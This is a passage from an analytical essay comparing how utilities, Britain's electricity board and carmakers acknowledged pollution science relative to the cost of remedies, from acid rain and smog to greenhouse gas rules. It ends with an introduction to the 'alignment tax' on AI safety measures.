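Utilities changed their minds about the cost of the 1990 law, as their cancelled scrubbers show. Signs that they revised their account of the science are much harder to find. Unlike DuPont, they had made no public promise that depended on the science, and once the law was in force they could comply without saying anything about lakes or trees.

In 2005 EPA issued a rule to cut sulphur dioxide emissions to 70% below their 2003 level, mainly to protect people's health. Some utilities sued in 2006, as did North Carolina and other states. Cheap compliance in the 1990s had not made the whole industry welcome stricter limits. But we can't infer from the lawsuit what the utilities believed about the science. The rule made plants in many states give up three permits for each ton emitted instead of one, and a company could object to that while accepting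 that the particles formed from sulphur dioxide were deadly.

The industry's statements about climate change are much better documented. *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* (2022), a study modelled on the ExxonMobil research, examined 188 documents from 1968 to 2019. Stokes describes the study in *Defiant Energy*. A 1977 EPRI article said that if climate change became a major concern, burning fossil fuels would be "essentially unacceptable". By the early 1990s utilities were promoting outright denial. EEI and Southern Company helped back a 1991 advertising campaign that mocked global warming with a picture of Chicken Little, and a 1993 EEI article promised "cooler days, warmer nights, and better vegetables". After 2000, according to the study itself, the industry's organisations moved from denial to arguments for delay.

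EEI was therefore denying climate science in the same years that its members were discovering how cheaply they could cut sulphur. Utilities may have learned nothing from acid rain, or the lesson may not have applied to carbon dioxide. A coal plant could cut sulphur by buying different coal, but all coal produces carbon dioxide, and in the 1990s there was no cheap way to remove it. The second explanation fits the idea that companies deny dangers they can't afford to fix, and the 1977 article suggests that the industry understood early on what the remedy would be. But to test it properly, we would need evidence that the same companies had come to accept the science of acid rain, and we don't have it.

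Forecasts of high costs also continued. In 2008 EEI commissioned a study of a Senate climate bill from a consulting firm. One of the firm's vice presidents had been a senior partner at the firm that produced the 1989 estimates. Weiss and Kong, who supported the bill, say the study was so flawed that several large utilities made EEI revise it. If so, some members were by then more careful about cost estimates than their trade association was.

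### Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board

For Britain, we have some of the kinds of internal documents that are missing for America. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board produced electricity for England and Wales, mostly from coal. According to figures that Ramus reproduces, Britain sent about 70% of its sulphur dioxide abroad in the early 1980s, much of it to Scandinavia.

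On 22 May 1984 the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that the relationship between power station emissions and the damage attributed to acid rain was "uncertain" (Hansard, 1984). Three days later her chief scientific adviser sent her a briefing, *Presentation on Acid Deposition* (Nicholson, 1984), for a private meeting with ministers and the Board. Nicholson expected the ministers to conclude that scientists understood the problem in lakes fairly well and that the long-term solution was to cut emissions from power stations and vehicles. He called the damage to forests "complex and poorly understood" and warned against expensive panic measures. His private advice was therefore firmer about lakes than Thatcher's public statement, though it was similarly uncertain about forests.

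The slides filed with the briefing, many of them apparently from the Board's research director, were more sceptical. One, headed "A little bit of sulphur does you good!", showed barley growing better with a small amount of sulphur dioxide in the air. Others suggested that the calcium in a lake helped determine whether it had fish, and that a drought might explain the dying trees in Sweden. Ministers saw these slides in private, which makes the slides better evidence of what the Board believed than an advertisement would be. But the Board was also trying to influence policy at that meeting, and it used the slides to stress how expensive scrubbers would be, at £135 million to £160 million for a large power station.

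The slides also estimated that importing low-sulphur coal could save £200 for every ton of sulphur dioxide it prevented, though with a question mark beside the figure. The Board doubted the science despite this possible saving. But five million tonnes of imported coal would have cut British emissions by only 2%, and the Board had close ties to the nationalised coal industry, so imports were not a realistic answer to the whole problem.

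The policy changed in 1986. In July a minister told Parliament that there was "a wide consensus among the scientists involved" about sulphur dioxide from Britain and other European countries (Hansard 1986). On 11 September the government announced that it would authorise scrubbers at three large power stations. Ramus writes that Britain first accepted the scientific evidence that year, when the Board recommended the scrubbers.

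A fall in cost can't explain the change. At the prices in the 1984 slides, scrubbers for three large stations would have cost about £405 million to £480 million. *Acid dispersion abatement* (Longhurst, Heath and Gibbs, 1995) puts the 1986 programme at £600 million, which is more even after two years of inflation, plus £180 million to replace lost generating capacity. New evidence and foreign pressure are more likely causes. The Board and the National Coal Board were paying for a joint study by the British, Norwegian and Swedish scientific academies. Thatcher wrote to the Board's chairman about "new evidence on acid rain", according to the catalogue of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Ministerial Private Office files*. Scandinavian governments were pressing Britain to act, and the European Community was negotiating limits on large power plants, which West Germany had favoured since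 1982.

After accepting that acid rain was a problem, the government kept playing down Britain's share of it. According to Hansard, a minister said in October 1986 that the new scrubbers would reduce sulphur deposition by only about 1 to 2% by 1997. Thatcher (1987) told a correspondent that acid rain was "a very real environmental problem", and added that Britain might be responsible for only 5 or 6% of the sulphur falling on Sweden.

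In 1988 a European directive required Britain to cut sulphur dioxide emissions from large plants to 60% below their 1980 level by 2003. A cheap way to do this came later, after the government privatised the industry in 1990. The new companies turned to gas-fired power stations and imported low-sulphur coal, which cost less than scrubbers. They abandoned the Board's plans for new coal plants. The directive had seemed to require scrubbers on 8,000 to 12,000 megawatts of capacity, but the companies fitted far fewer. By 1993 emissions were already 24% below the legal limit, mostly because of gas, nuclear power and the closure of old plants.

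Gas made the target easy to meet, but it came too late to have changed what anyone believed about acid rain. The new companies also cut no more sulphur than they had to when cutting it cost them money. Longhurst and colleagues, who favoured scrubbers and regretted the change of plan, report that Drax, the first station in the 1986 programme, sometimes ran with its scrubbers off so that it could sell electricity more cheaply.

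## Smog, 1953 to 1969: how carmakers admitted the part that was cheap to fix

On 19 February 1953 Kenneth Hahn, one of the five supervisors who ran Los Angeles County, wrote to Henry Ford II about smog. Hahn (1953) told him that the county had about two million cars and that their exhaust appeared to be part of the problem. He asked whether any device could reduce the fumes, and whether a manufacturer could produce it cheaply. Ford's News Department replied in March that the company's engineers felt exhaust vapours "are dissipated in the atmosphere quickly and do not present an air-pollution problem", and that its researchers had therefore done no experiments aimed at eliminating them.

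In this case, the carmakers' beliefs may have affected the cost of the remedy, rather than the other way round, because a company that sees no danger has little reason to look for a cheap way to reduce it.

Ford was wrong, but scientists still disagreed about the cause of smog. Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had linked it to car exhaust in 1950. The Stanford Research Institute, working for the oil industry, disputed his theory. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*, a detailed history of early emissions law, describes how the carmakers' engineers changed their minds. In January 1954 a committee of them visited Los Angeles. Most had never experienced severe smog, and in the words of two Chrysler engineers, the trip made them "believers". A year later the Stanford institute conceded that exhaust was the largest single source of hydrocarbons (mostly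 unburned fuel) in the city's air. It recommended devices to cut cars' hydrocarbon emissions by at least 60%.

The engineers changed their minds when there was no affordable remedy, and they seem to have been persuaded by what they saw and read. Even in 1959, a committee of California legislators put the cheapest exhaust device at $125 to $200 a car. The committee's report is among the records that the carmakers' lawyers later selected for the Supreme Court in General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971).

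But the industry accepted only that cars contributed to smog, and still disputed how much it mattered. In January 1959 John Gordon, the president of General Motors (GM), told Hahn that research had "failed to show any unmistakable effects on health" and that there was no cause for immediate alarm, even in Los Angeles.

### The crankcase valve

Prosecutors later collected many of the carmakers' internal documents, so we know more about the carmakers' private discussions than about those of the American utilities. Much of the evidence comes from a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Representative Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). The prosecutors who wrote it wanted to bring criminal charges and presumably chose quotations that supported them, and no court ever tested their case.

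A car without emission controls pollutes in three ways. Burned and partly burned fuel leaves through the exhaust, and some fuel evaporates from the tank and carburettor. Some also leaks past the pistons into the crankcase, the casing at the bottom of the engine, and escapes through a tube. A simple valve can send the crankcase vapours back into the engine to burn. Military vehicles had used such valves since before the Second World War to keep out mud and sand.

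In July 1959 GM researchers told a committee of the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), the industry's trade group, that crankcase vapours were a much bigger source of hydrocarbons than anyone had assumed. The following January they estimated that these vapours made up 40% of a car's hydrocarbon emissions, excluding losses from the carburettor. Other scientists were sceptical, and some thought the share might be as low as 10 to 15%. The prosecutors used an estimate of 25%.

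In November 1959 the AMA announced that its members would voluntarily fit the valve to new cars sold in California, starting with the 1961 models, for about $10 a car. They had not finished testing it. In a memo dated 13 November, W. S. Berry of American Motors listed the reasons for announcing it early. One was the chance to greatly reduce emissions at a relatively low cost. Another was that California officials would settle their exhaust recommendations at a hearing on 4 December. An announcement before then would "possibly slow down any regulatory action", Berry wrote, and might deter Governor Pat Brown from calling a special legislative session on air pollution.

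The announcement achieved little of this. In December the officials recommended standards that would cut exhaust hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 60%, though they soon agreed to review them in light of new data on crankcase gases. Brown called his special session in 1960. The resulting law created a state board to test devices and made exhaust controls compulsory one year after the board approved two of them.

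The carmakers then resisted fitting the crankcase valve in the rest of the country. In June 1961 the AMA asked its members for every reason they could think of not to do this. A GM engineer said it was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The assistant chief engineer of Cadillac wrote that nothing prevented his division from making the valve standard on its 1963 models, but that life would be easier without it. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit it to all their 1962 cars, but neither did.

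A senator and the federal health secretary had both threatened a law by December 1961, when the industry gave in and promised the valve on all 1963 models. So the carmakers were unwilling to spend even $10 nationwide voluntarily. Ford later dropped the valve from most of its 1964 models except in states that required it, and restored it in 1965.

### Admitting one part of a problem

A partial remedy gives a company a reason to emphasise the part of a danger it fixes. Suppose, leaving evaporation aside, that Los Angeles needed the 60% cut in hydrocarbons that the Stanford institute recommended. If 40% of the hydrocarbons came from the crankcase, the valve would deliver two thirds of the required cut, and carmakers would have to cut exhaust emissions by only a third. If 10% came from the crankcase, they would have to cut exhaust emissions by more than half. GM's high estimate for the crankcase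 admitted to more pollution from that source, but it made exhaust, which was expensive to control, look less urgent.

The estimate may still have been honest. GM's researchers presented it to engineers from other organisations who could challenge it, and none of the published documents suggests that they inflated it. But the industry saw how useful the valve could be. In May 1961 William Sherman of the AMA recommended accepting it nationwide, partly because this would let the industry make "a very big distinction" between inexpensive valves and the costlier exhaust devices meant for California. He thought this could help "to position the industry for the future". A year earlier J. D. Ullman, a technical expert at DuPont who had visited the carmakers, had predicted that they would give the valve as much credit as possible for reducing hydrocarbons.

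This is partial acknowledgment, in which a company admits the part of a danger that it can fix cheaply and uses the admission to delay action on the rest. The committee that thought tall chimneys could solve Europe's sulphur problem also matched its view of the danger to a cheap remedy, but there is no sign that it did so on purpose.

Carmakers were slow to acknowledge fuel evaporation, which suggests that a low price wasn't enough to produce an admission. A GM researcher reported in 1958 that evaporation released as many hydrocarbons as the tailpipe. The AMA finished its own report on evaporation in 1961 but didn't clear it for release to California officials until 1965. In 1966 the oil company Esso fitted charcoal filters to cars from GM, Ford and Chrysler. Esso's researchers said the filter caught more than 95% of the vapour and would cost $5 to $7, but carmakers still maintained that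 no practical system existed.

Carmakers were also slow to accept that nitrogen oxides were dangerous. In February 1967 Harry Barr, a GM vice president, told senators that the company was "not convinced" these gases were a serious health problem. No carmaker had a device to control them at the time, although an independent inventor, George Cornelius, had been offering one since 1960.

| Source of pollution | Remedy | Estimated cost per car | Carmakers' response |
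|---|---|---|---|
| Crankcase | Ventilation valve | About $10 (AMA) | Emphasised the source and offered the valve in California |
| Exhaust hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Converter or afterburner | $125–200 (California legislators, 1959) | Accepted that exhaust contributed to smog, but delayed controls |
| Evaporation | Charcoal filter | $5–7 (Esso) | Said there was no practical system |
| Nitrogen oxides | Recycling exhaust gas | Negligible (Cornelius's employee) | Doubted the harm to health |

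The last two estimates come from people who hoped to sell their devices, so the true costs may have been higher. Besides price, the crankcase valve and the charcoal filter differed in the pressure on carmakers. The carmakers offered the valve only days before the hearing on exhaust standards, when they had something to gain from a gesture. For years they faced no such pressure over evaporation. In September 1964, after California officials said they were about to set limits, GM concluded that it had to start developing controls.

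### The agreement to move together

In 1955 the members of the AMA signed an agreement to share patents on exhaust controls without charging each other royalties. In January 1958 the AMA's engineering committee reaffirmed an understanding that any device the industry might use would have "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date." The committee had just read a report arguing that no company should expect to gain an advantage by offering one first.

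The arrangement removed the main reason a company with a cheap remedy would support regulation. DuPont could hope to profit from limits on CFCs because few competitors could make the substitutes. A carmaker that invented a good exhaust device would have had to give it to its rivals and wait until they were ready to use it. Outside inventors also had less to gain, because if one licensed a device to a carmaker for 10 cents a car, the others could have it for the same price. A grand juror investigating the industry told the AMA's patent manager that such an inventor was "hooked".

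Chrysler strained the agreement. Its engineers had found that they could meet California's exhaust standards largely by adjusting the carburettor and spark timing, without a converter or afterburner. They called this the Cleaner Air Package. In 1961 Donald Diggs, a manager at DuPont, asked Charles Heinen of Chrysler why the company didn't apply for California's approval. Heinen replied that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler severely.

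Chrysler applied anyway in 1963, and in 1964 it supplied about 1,000 cars with the package to Los Angeles County, which said it would buy only such cars for its fleet. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on a report about the dispute that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers" by taking the publicity and the sales while giving up nothing. Chrysler's managers apologized to Ford and said they wanted to cooperate again. Chrysler left the package off its other cars until the whole industry adopted exhaust controls.

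This comparison between firms with different costs was missing for the utilities. Chrysler had the cheapest remedy and moved first, as one would expect if cost matters. But the documents don't show that Chrysler's managers thought smog was more dangerous than Ford's managers did, and Chrysler had an obvious commercial reason to go ahead.

The agreement also had points in its favor. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* pointed out that the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution. Los Angeles officials praised their cooperation in 1958. When the Cleaner Air Package proved cheaper than other companies' devices, some of those companies switched to it in 1967 without paying Chrysler. Sharing a remedy makes it cheaper for every company that uses it, but also gives each company less reason to develop one.

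### Four devices from outside the industry

Under the 1960 law, carmakers didn't have to control exhaust until California's board had approved two devices, so they were exempt as long as nobody had a device good enough to approve. In July 1963, people in the industry told officials from the board that a solution was probably seven to ten years away. But at an engineering conference in March 1962, GM and Ford had already described systems that pumped air into the hot exhaust to burn off the remaining fuel.

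By early 1964 the board was close to approving devices from several companies outside the car industry. In January the AMA's engineering committee set a goal of meeting the exhaust standards with the 1967 models, a year later than the law was likely to require. On 9 March Sherman wrote to his superior that the industry had "the objective of holding the line until 1967 models". Sherman advised him to "shrug it off or ignore it" if the subject came up in the next month or two, since the outside companies might withdraw their devices. The AMA announced the 1967 goal the next day.

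On 17 June the board approved four devices. Three were catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to burn off pollutants in the exhaust, and the fourth was an afterburner, which burns them in a flame. The approvals made exhaust controls compulsory on most 1966 models. Nine days later, a confidential Ford memo stated that in its dealings with California, Ford was aiming to meet the standards when production of the 1967 models began, but that internally it was preparing to meet them a year earlier. The memo recommended that 1967 "remain our public posture".

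That posture lasted only a few more weeks. On 12 August GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would fit their own systems to most of their 1966 cars in California. The same day, the board passed resolutions thanking them.

The carmakers never used any of the four approved devices on new cars. J. B. Askew, who chaired the board, testified that the board had not been satisfied with the three converters and had approved them to force the industry to use its own systems, which worked better. Staff reported that there wasn't enough evidence of how the afterburner would perform after 12,000 miles. The outside devices weren't especially cheap, either. A Los Angeles official later recalled that one of them would have cost $85 to $90 on a used car.

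An outside supplier's device can therefore change an industry's behaviour even if it is neither cheap nor good enough to buy. After June 1964 the carmakers could no longer tell California that nobody knew how to meet its standards. They also faced a legal deadline and might have to fit another company's equipment. Without the 1960 law, they might have ignored the four devices, as they had ignored Esso's filter.

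Chrysler also put pressure on its competitors. Diggs wrote in July 1964 that GM and Ford would find it hard to wait until 1967 if California approved Chrysler's package. Engineering problems may also explain some of the delay. GM needed five or six months of urgent work in 1964 to develop an air pump for its system, and the board had to exempt a small share of the 1966 models. But John Caplan, a senior GM engineer, privately agreed in 1965 that the approval of the four devices had brought the industry's target forward by a year.

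The threat from outside suppliers was hard to repeat. In 1967 California's health department reported that carmakers had removed much of the incentive to develop more independent devices by rejecting the existing ones. A supplier won't keep spending money on devices if their only effect is to push carmakers to make their own.

### The antitrust case

In January 1965 Los Angeles County asked the US attorney general to investigate whether carmakers had conspired to hold back smog controls. A federal grand jury began hearing evidence in 1966. The prosecutors recommended criminal charges in a memorandum, but in January 1969 the Justice Department filed a civil suit instead. It accused the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four main carmakers of "hindering and delaying" the development of pollution controls.

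The case never went to trial. The government announced a settlement in September, and a later Justice Department filing dates the final judgment to 29 October 1969. The settlement ended the patent agreement and barred the companies from making new agreements to exchange this technology or coordinate publicity about it, but it didn't require them to admit wrongdoing. The judge sealed the grand jury's records, which is why the memorandum Burton published two years later is so valuable.

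The prosecutors did not accept every accusation against the carmakers. They found too little evidence that the companies had agreed to boycott outside devices, since the systems the companies chose compared well on cost and performance. They also found that sales figures didn't support a story that GM had rewarded a parts supplier, TRW, for delaying its own device. These findings make the rest of the memorandum somewhat more credible.

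Eighteen states later asked the Supreme Court to order carmakers to install controls on new and used vehicles. General Motors et al.'s *Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1971) argued that such an order was unnecessary because Congress had passed a strict clean air law in 1970. The Court dismissed the states' case.

### What the documents show about belief

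Most of the published documents are about tactics. The carmakers' managers and engineers wrote to one another about dates, publicity, costs and what to tell California, and seldom discussed whether smog was harmful. These letters show that some of what carmakers told officials was misleading, but it's much less clear that the companies privately believed smog was a grave danger.

A TRW document from May 1959 comes closest to recording a private opinion. It reports that James Chandler of Ford, who helped lead the AMA's smog committee, had said one of the committee's functions was to "contain" the problem. He thought smog was not bad enough to justify the enormous cost of installing three million afterburners. At the legislators' prices, the afterburners would have cost $375 million to $600 million, while crankcase valves for the same number of cars would have cost $30 million. Someone who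 thought preventing smog was worth $100 million would have accepted the valves and rejected the afterburners without changing their opinion of smog.

Better remedies don't appear to have changed such opinions. By January 1965, carmakers had exhaust controls they were willing to sell, and their trade association, the AMA, had promised them for California five months earlier. Yet that month the AMA wrote in a memo for its own engineering committees that the industry was "not convinced" that cars in the rest of the country needed the controls, which would burden motorists. Since the memo was internal, the doubt may have been sincere, though the AMA could also have been rehearsing an argument for public use.

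Some GM scientists wanted the company to do more. The scientific director of its laboratories complained in 1959 that work on exhaust was at "a minimal level", and the head of the laboratories wrote in 1962 that the problem needed more attention. Neither cited a cheaper remedy as his reason.

In December 1965 GM asked Caplan to review a chapter on pollution in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's book attacking the car industry. Caplan thought he could easily refute the charge that carmakers had failed to recognise smog or to work on it. He was less confident about refuting the charge that they used what they had learned only when legislators and the public forced them to. "Development of material to refute this criticism is difficult," he wrote.

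## Vehicle emissions since 1970: acceptance of the science without support for the rules

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 1975 car models to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, and set a strict limit on nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade body for makers of emission controls, explains that legislators knew the technology to meet these limits did not exist. Most of them thought the industry would develop it only if a rule forced it to. "There was a lot of fear, because we didn't know how to do it," a GM engineer recalls in Environmental Protection's *Converting the masses* (1999).

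Most carmakers turned to the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that holds ceramic pebbles or a ceramic honeycomb thinly coated with a metal such as platinum. On the hot metal, carbon monoxide combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, and unburned fuel turns into carbon dioxide and water. The reactions don't use up the metal, but lead in the exhaust can cover it and keep the other gases away. At the time, refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, so EPA ordered petrol stations to offer unleaded petrol by January 1975 (Carlson 2026, *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*). The early converters did little about nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen instead of gaining it.

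### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The law let EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, delay the 1975 limits by one year if carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them and effective technology was not available. In 1972, Volvo, Chrysler, Ford, GM and International Harvester applied for a delay. Ruckelshaus held three weeks of hearings and refused. In February 1973 an appeals court told him to reconsider, and he held more hearings in March. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) contains the full text of his decision.

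In 1972 the argument was about whether any car could stay within the emission limits for 50,000 miles, as the law required. None had yet done it. By March 1973 three of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet had succeeded, and two more had come close. Every carmaker still said that catalytic converters were not ready, but GM now put more weight on the difficulty of mass production. It warned that it had rushed its usual procedures for testing machinery and that serious unforeseen problems were very likely.

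EPA's staff used the companies' test results to estimate how many of their cars could meet the 1975 limits. The estimates were deliberately cautious.

| Company | Share of its sales that could meet the limits | Position in March 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| GM | 93% | Wanted a delay, but would fit converters in California |
| Ford | 55% | The same; feared legal liability if converters failed |
| American Motors | 26% | Reluctantly accepted a limited introduction |
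| Chrysler | None | Opposed even a limited introduction in 1975 |

GM asked for a delay, even though on these figures it could meet the limits far more easily than its rivals and so, by the reasoning in the DuPont case, stood to gain customers from them. Its worries about production may have been real. It may also have doubted that the government would enforce a rule that shut a competitor down, and without enforcement the limits would not have hurt its rivals. Ruckelshaus had serious doubts about Chrysler's good faith, but he did not rule against the company, mainly because doing so could have forced it to close in 1975.

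Honda's CVCC engine reduced pollution by changing the combustion chamber, so it needed no converter, and every Honda that EPA tested easily met the 1975 limits. The activist Ralph Nader used this to mock Detroit's carmakers in a column, *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*. Like the four devices that California approved in 1964, the engine made it harder for the big carmakers to say that nobody could meet the limits. But American companies estimated that they would need until about 1978 to introduce it widely, and even Honda didn't expect any American cars to use it by 1975.

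Honda says in *The CVCC Engine* that it developed the engine out of social responsibility and not for profit. A company's own history is weak evidence of its motives. Honda also had a good commercial reason to build the engine, whatever its managers thought about smog, because it sold a disproportionate share of its cars in California, where emission limits were strictest.

The makers of converters and their parts had the most to gain from strict limits, but two of the seven that testified, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, supported the carmakers' warnings about production. Ruckelshaus gave this evidence weight because it went against the companies' financial interests. But they also had reason to please the carmakers, who were their only large customers. Engelhard Industries testified that Chrysler had refused to buy its converters partly because of Engelhard's aggressive testimony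 in 1972. Chrysler had chosen Universal Oil Products instead, saving about $5 a car, although all nine of Chrysler's long-distance tests of honeycomb converters had used Engelhard's. Ruckelshaus found Engelhard's account of a key meeting more probable than Chrysler's, but couldn't determine whether Chrysler had acted out of resentment.

In April 1973 Ruckelshaus delayed the national limits by a year. He set weaker temporary limits for the country and stricter ones for California, where all new cars, about a tenth of national sales, would need catalytic converters.

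### What carmakers said about harm

In November 1969 the government presented carmakers with health-based targets for 1975 and stricter ones for 1980. GM's president told reporters afterwards that the industry could meet the targets, "providing we obtain enough time". Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the work on the 1970 law, later said that nobody from the industry had challenged the health basis of the targets. He also said that Congress kept the 1980 targets and only brought forward the date.

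Chrysler, whose president had attended the 1969 meeting, ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* on 13 March 1973, the day after the second hearings opened. The advertisement said the limits "go beyond what is necessary to protect our health" and would not make the air significantly cleaner.

In a fact sheet that month, EPA listed similar arguments from other critics in the car and oil industries, without naming the companies. The critics said that natural sources emitted more pollution than cars, and that average carbon monoxide levels in city streets were too low to threaten health. EPA answered that natural emissions were spread across the world while cars were concentrated in cities, and that an average doesn't reflect the risk to people who breathe the most pollution or are most vulnerable to it. *The Wall Street Journal* supported the delay but told carmakers that they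 were in no position to make credible claims about public health and "should not even try".

In 1964 Chrysler had the cheapest way to meet California's exhaust limits and was the first to offer it. By 1973 it was furthest from meeting the new limits and was advertising doubts that they were necessary. This change would fit the idea that a company's stated belief depends on the cost of the remedy, but the belief could also have come first. Chrysler spent about a third as much on emission control per dollar of sales as GM and Ford did, and managers who thought the limits unnecessary would have had less reason to prepare for them. The advertisement disputed only the need for such a large cut, so Chrysler could have accepted in both years that exhaust was harmful.

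The expected cost of the converter was falling while these doubts appeared. A 1972 government report that relied on industry data had used a figure of $500 a car. By March 1973 EPA expected $150 to $300 for 1975 models and up to about $350 for 1976 models. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a 1975 car's controls would cost $160 more than a 1973 car's, including $57 for the converter. The forecasts fell by at least 30% within about a year, while the industry's public statements about health became more hostile. Chrysler still had no car that could pass, so the approaching deadline probably mattered more to it than the lower price.

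Carmakers met the full limits years later using three-way converters, which also remove nitrogen oxides. These needed sensors and precise control of the fuel mixture, so the final cost of complying with the 1970 law isn't directly comparable with the 1973 forecasts for the first converters. But the law, like the ozone treaty, led companies to develop a cheaper remedy.

### After the converter became standard

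Carmakers developed the converter while lobbying against the deadline, which Congress eventually extended to 1981. New cars are now 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Carlson, but the industry still opposes some tighter limits on the pollutants that cause smog.

In August 2025 Michael Hartrick of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly every major carmaker in America except Tesla, asked EPA to loosen its newest limits on these pollutants. He didn't dispute that exhaust harms health, but argued in *Testimony Before EPA* (Hartrick 2025) that the limits added hundreds of dollars to the cost of a petrol car and were based on an assumption that electric car sales would grow quickly.

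The industry's public argument has changed since 1973, but its lobbying has changed much less. We can't credit the cheap converter with the change in argument, because half a century of medical research could also explain it. The cost of further cuts helps explain the continued opposition. A converter removes most of the pollution cheaply, but removing the rest can still be expensive, so a carmaker can accept that exhaust is dangerous and still think a further reduction isn't worth the money.

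### Greenhouse gases and the split over California

Catalytic converters can't reduce carbon dioxide emissions, since they produce the gas. To emit less, a car has to burn less fuel or run on electricity. EPA's power to set limits rested on its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles threaten public health and welfare.

Carmakers had largely stopped disputing climate science before electric cars were affordable. By early 2000, Ford, DaimlerChrysler and GM had left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group that questioned the science. When other industries later challenged the EPA's greenhouse gas rules, the Association of Global Automakers and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to reject one of the petitions.

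In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to weaken the federal limits and end California's power to set its own. Ford, Volkswagen, BMW and Honda voluntarily pledged to meet California's limits, according to WardsAuto. GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in the lawsuit over California's powers.

The companies didn't take sides according to whether they had a long-range electric car. GM had been selling the electric Bolt since 2016, while neither Ford nor Honda had an electric car with a similar range. Joe Biden's victory in the November 2020 presidential election changed the likely future rules, and GM withdrew from the lawsuit less than three weeks later, with no change in its technology.

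The main trade association also changed its position depending on who was in power. It joined the government's side in court to defend the weaker limits of 2020, as the cover of the *Brief of Amici Curiae Senator Tom Carper* shows. In 2024 it joined EPA's side again, along with Ford, in a case over the Biden administration's much stricter limits. By 2025 the association was calling those limits unachievable.

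Carmakers' desire for stable rules explains some of this. They plan models years ahead, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments on Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding and Greenhouse Gas Vehicle Standards* (2025) says that each change of policy puts billions of dollars at risk. Expected costs had also risen. According to Hartrick, EPA had assumed that electric cars would make up more than 30% of sales by 2027 and about 70% by 2032, but their share in July 2025 was 9.8%. Congress had cut the subsidies for buying them.

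### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In August 2025 EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. Tesla, which sells only electric cars, opposed the repeal. Axios' *Tesla urges EPA not to smash foundation for climate rules* (2025) quotes its statement that the finding was "based on a robust factual and scientific record". Tesla also said the finding and the limits had given it a stable basis for its investments, though it wanted simpler rules.

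Ford wanted EPA to weaken the emissions limits but keep them. Its spokesperson told The Detroit News (2025) that the standard should "align with science and customer choice" and become stricter over time. In its filing, Ford argued that eliminating the limits was unlikely to give the industry long-term stability. Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, also asked for weaker limits but said less about whether EPA should repeal the finding, according to ArcaMax.

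In its filing, the trade association mostly argued about feasibility and law, and none of the five appendices is about climate science. It pointed out that companies selling petrol cars had reduced tailpipe greenhouse gases by an average of 0.8% a year between 2013 and 2023, while the limits for 2023 to 2026 required improvements of 5% to 10% a year. It asked EPA to set weaker limits in case the repeal failed. It also warned EPA against one of the agency's own arguments, that no vehicle technology could have a measurable effect on climate change, because under the law EPA "shall" regulate dangerous pollutants.

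Tesla, which sold only electric cars, defended both the science and the rules, while companies that mainly sold petrol cars attacked the rules but said little against the science. Tesla's statement about the science may have been sincere, but the company also had a strong financial reason to make it, because carmakers that beat the limits can sell credits to those that miss them, and Tesla sells such credits. People who worry about climate change may also be more likely to start or join an electric car company, in which case their beliefs would explain the company's technology rather than result from it.

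Carmakers that wanted protection from both lawsuits and state limits had little to gain from a public dispute about whether their emissions were harmful. Chemnick, Cama and Lee (2025), in *Industry groups praise endangerment rollback, but they fret about lawsuits*, report that car and fossil fuel groups feared the repeal would expose them to lawsuits over their emissions. In 2011 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Clean Air Act blocks certain federal lawsuits over greenhouse gases. The association argued that this protection would survive the repeal and that states would still be unable to set their own limits.

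EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 April (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). Tesla had warned that repealing the finding would harm human health. In June the association told a federal court that reinstating the Biden-era limits during the litigation would have "disastrous consequences" for carmakers and consumers (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). The main case was still pending in November.

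## What safety measures cost AI developers

Carmakers could state the cost of a catalytic converter in dollars per car. The cost of AI safety is harder to state because developers spend money on research and computing but also lose time and sales, and not all of this appears in their accounts.

The idea of an alignment tax goes back at least to 2017. The entry on the term at the EA Forum, a discussion site, cites a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about how much development time alignment would add. In *Current work in AI alignment*, a 2019 conference talk, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2020) used the term for the cost of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values. He distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. Developers could be persuaded individually or helped to agree to pay it together. The tax could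 be reduced by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by making the existing kinds easier to align. If developers need less persuading to pay a smaller tax, reducing it also makes it easier to get them to pay.

### The parts of the tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who was leading safety work at OpenAI, divided the cost of safety measures into lost performance, development effort and delay.

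A model loses performance if safety training makes it worse at something customers want, such as translation. Leike suggests measuring the loss by how much extra computing the safer model needs to catch up. Suppose it does as well as the original only if it writes two answers to every question and picks the better one. It then uses twice as much computing, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers, but only for a tenth of its tasks, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which a reader's comment on Leike's arithmetic corrects.)

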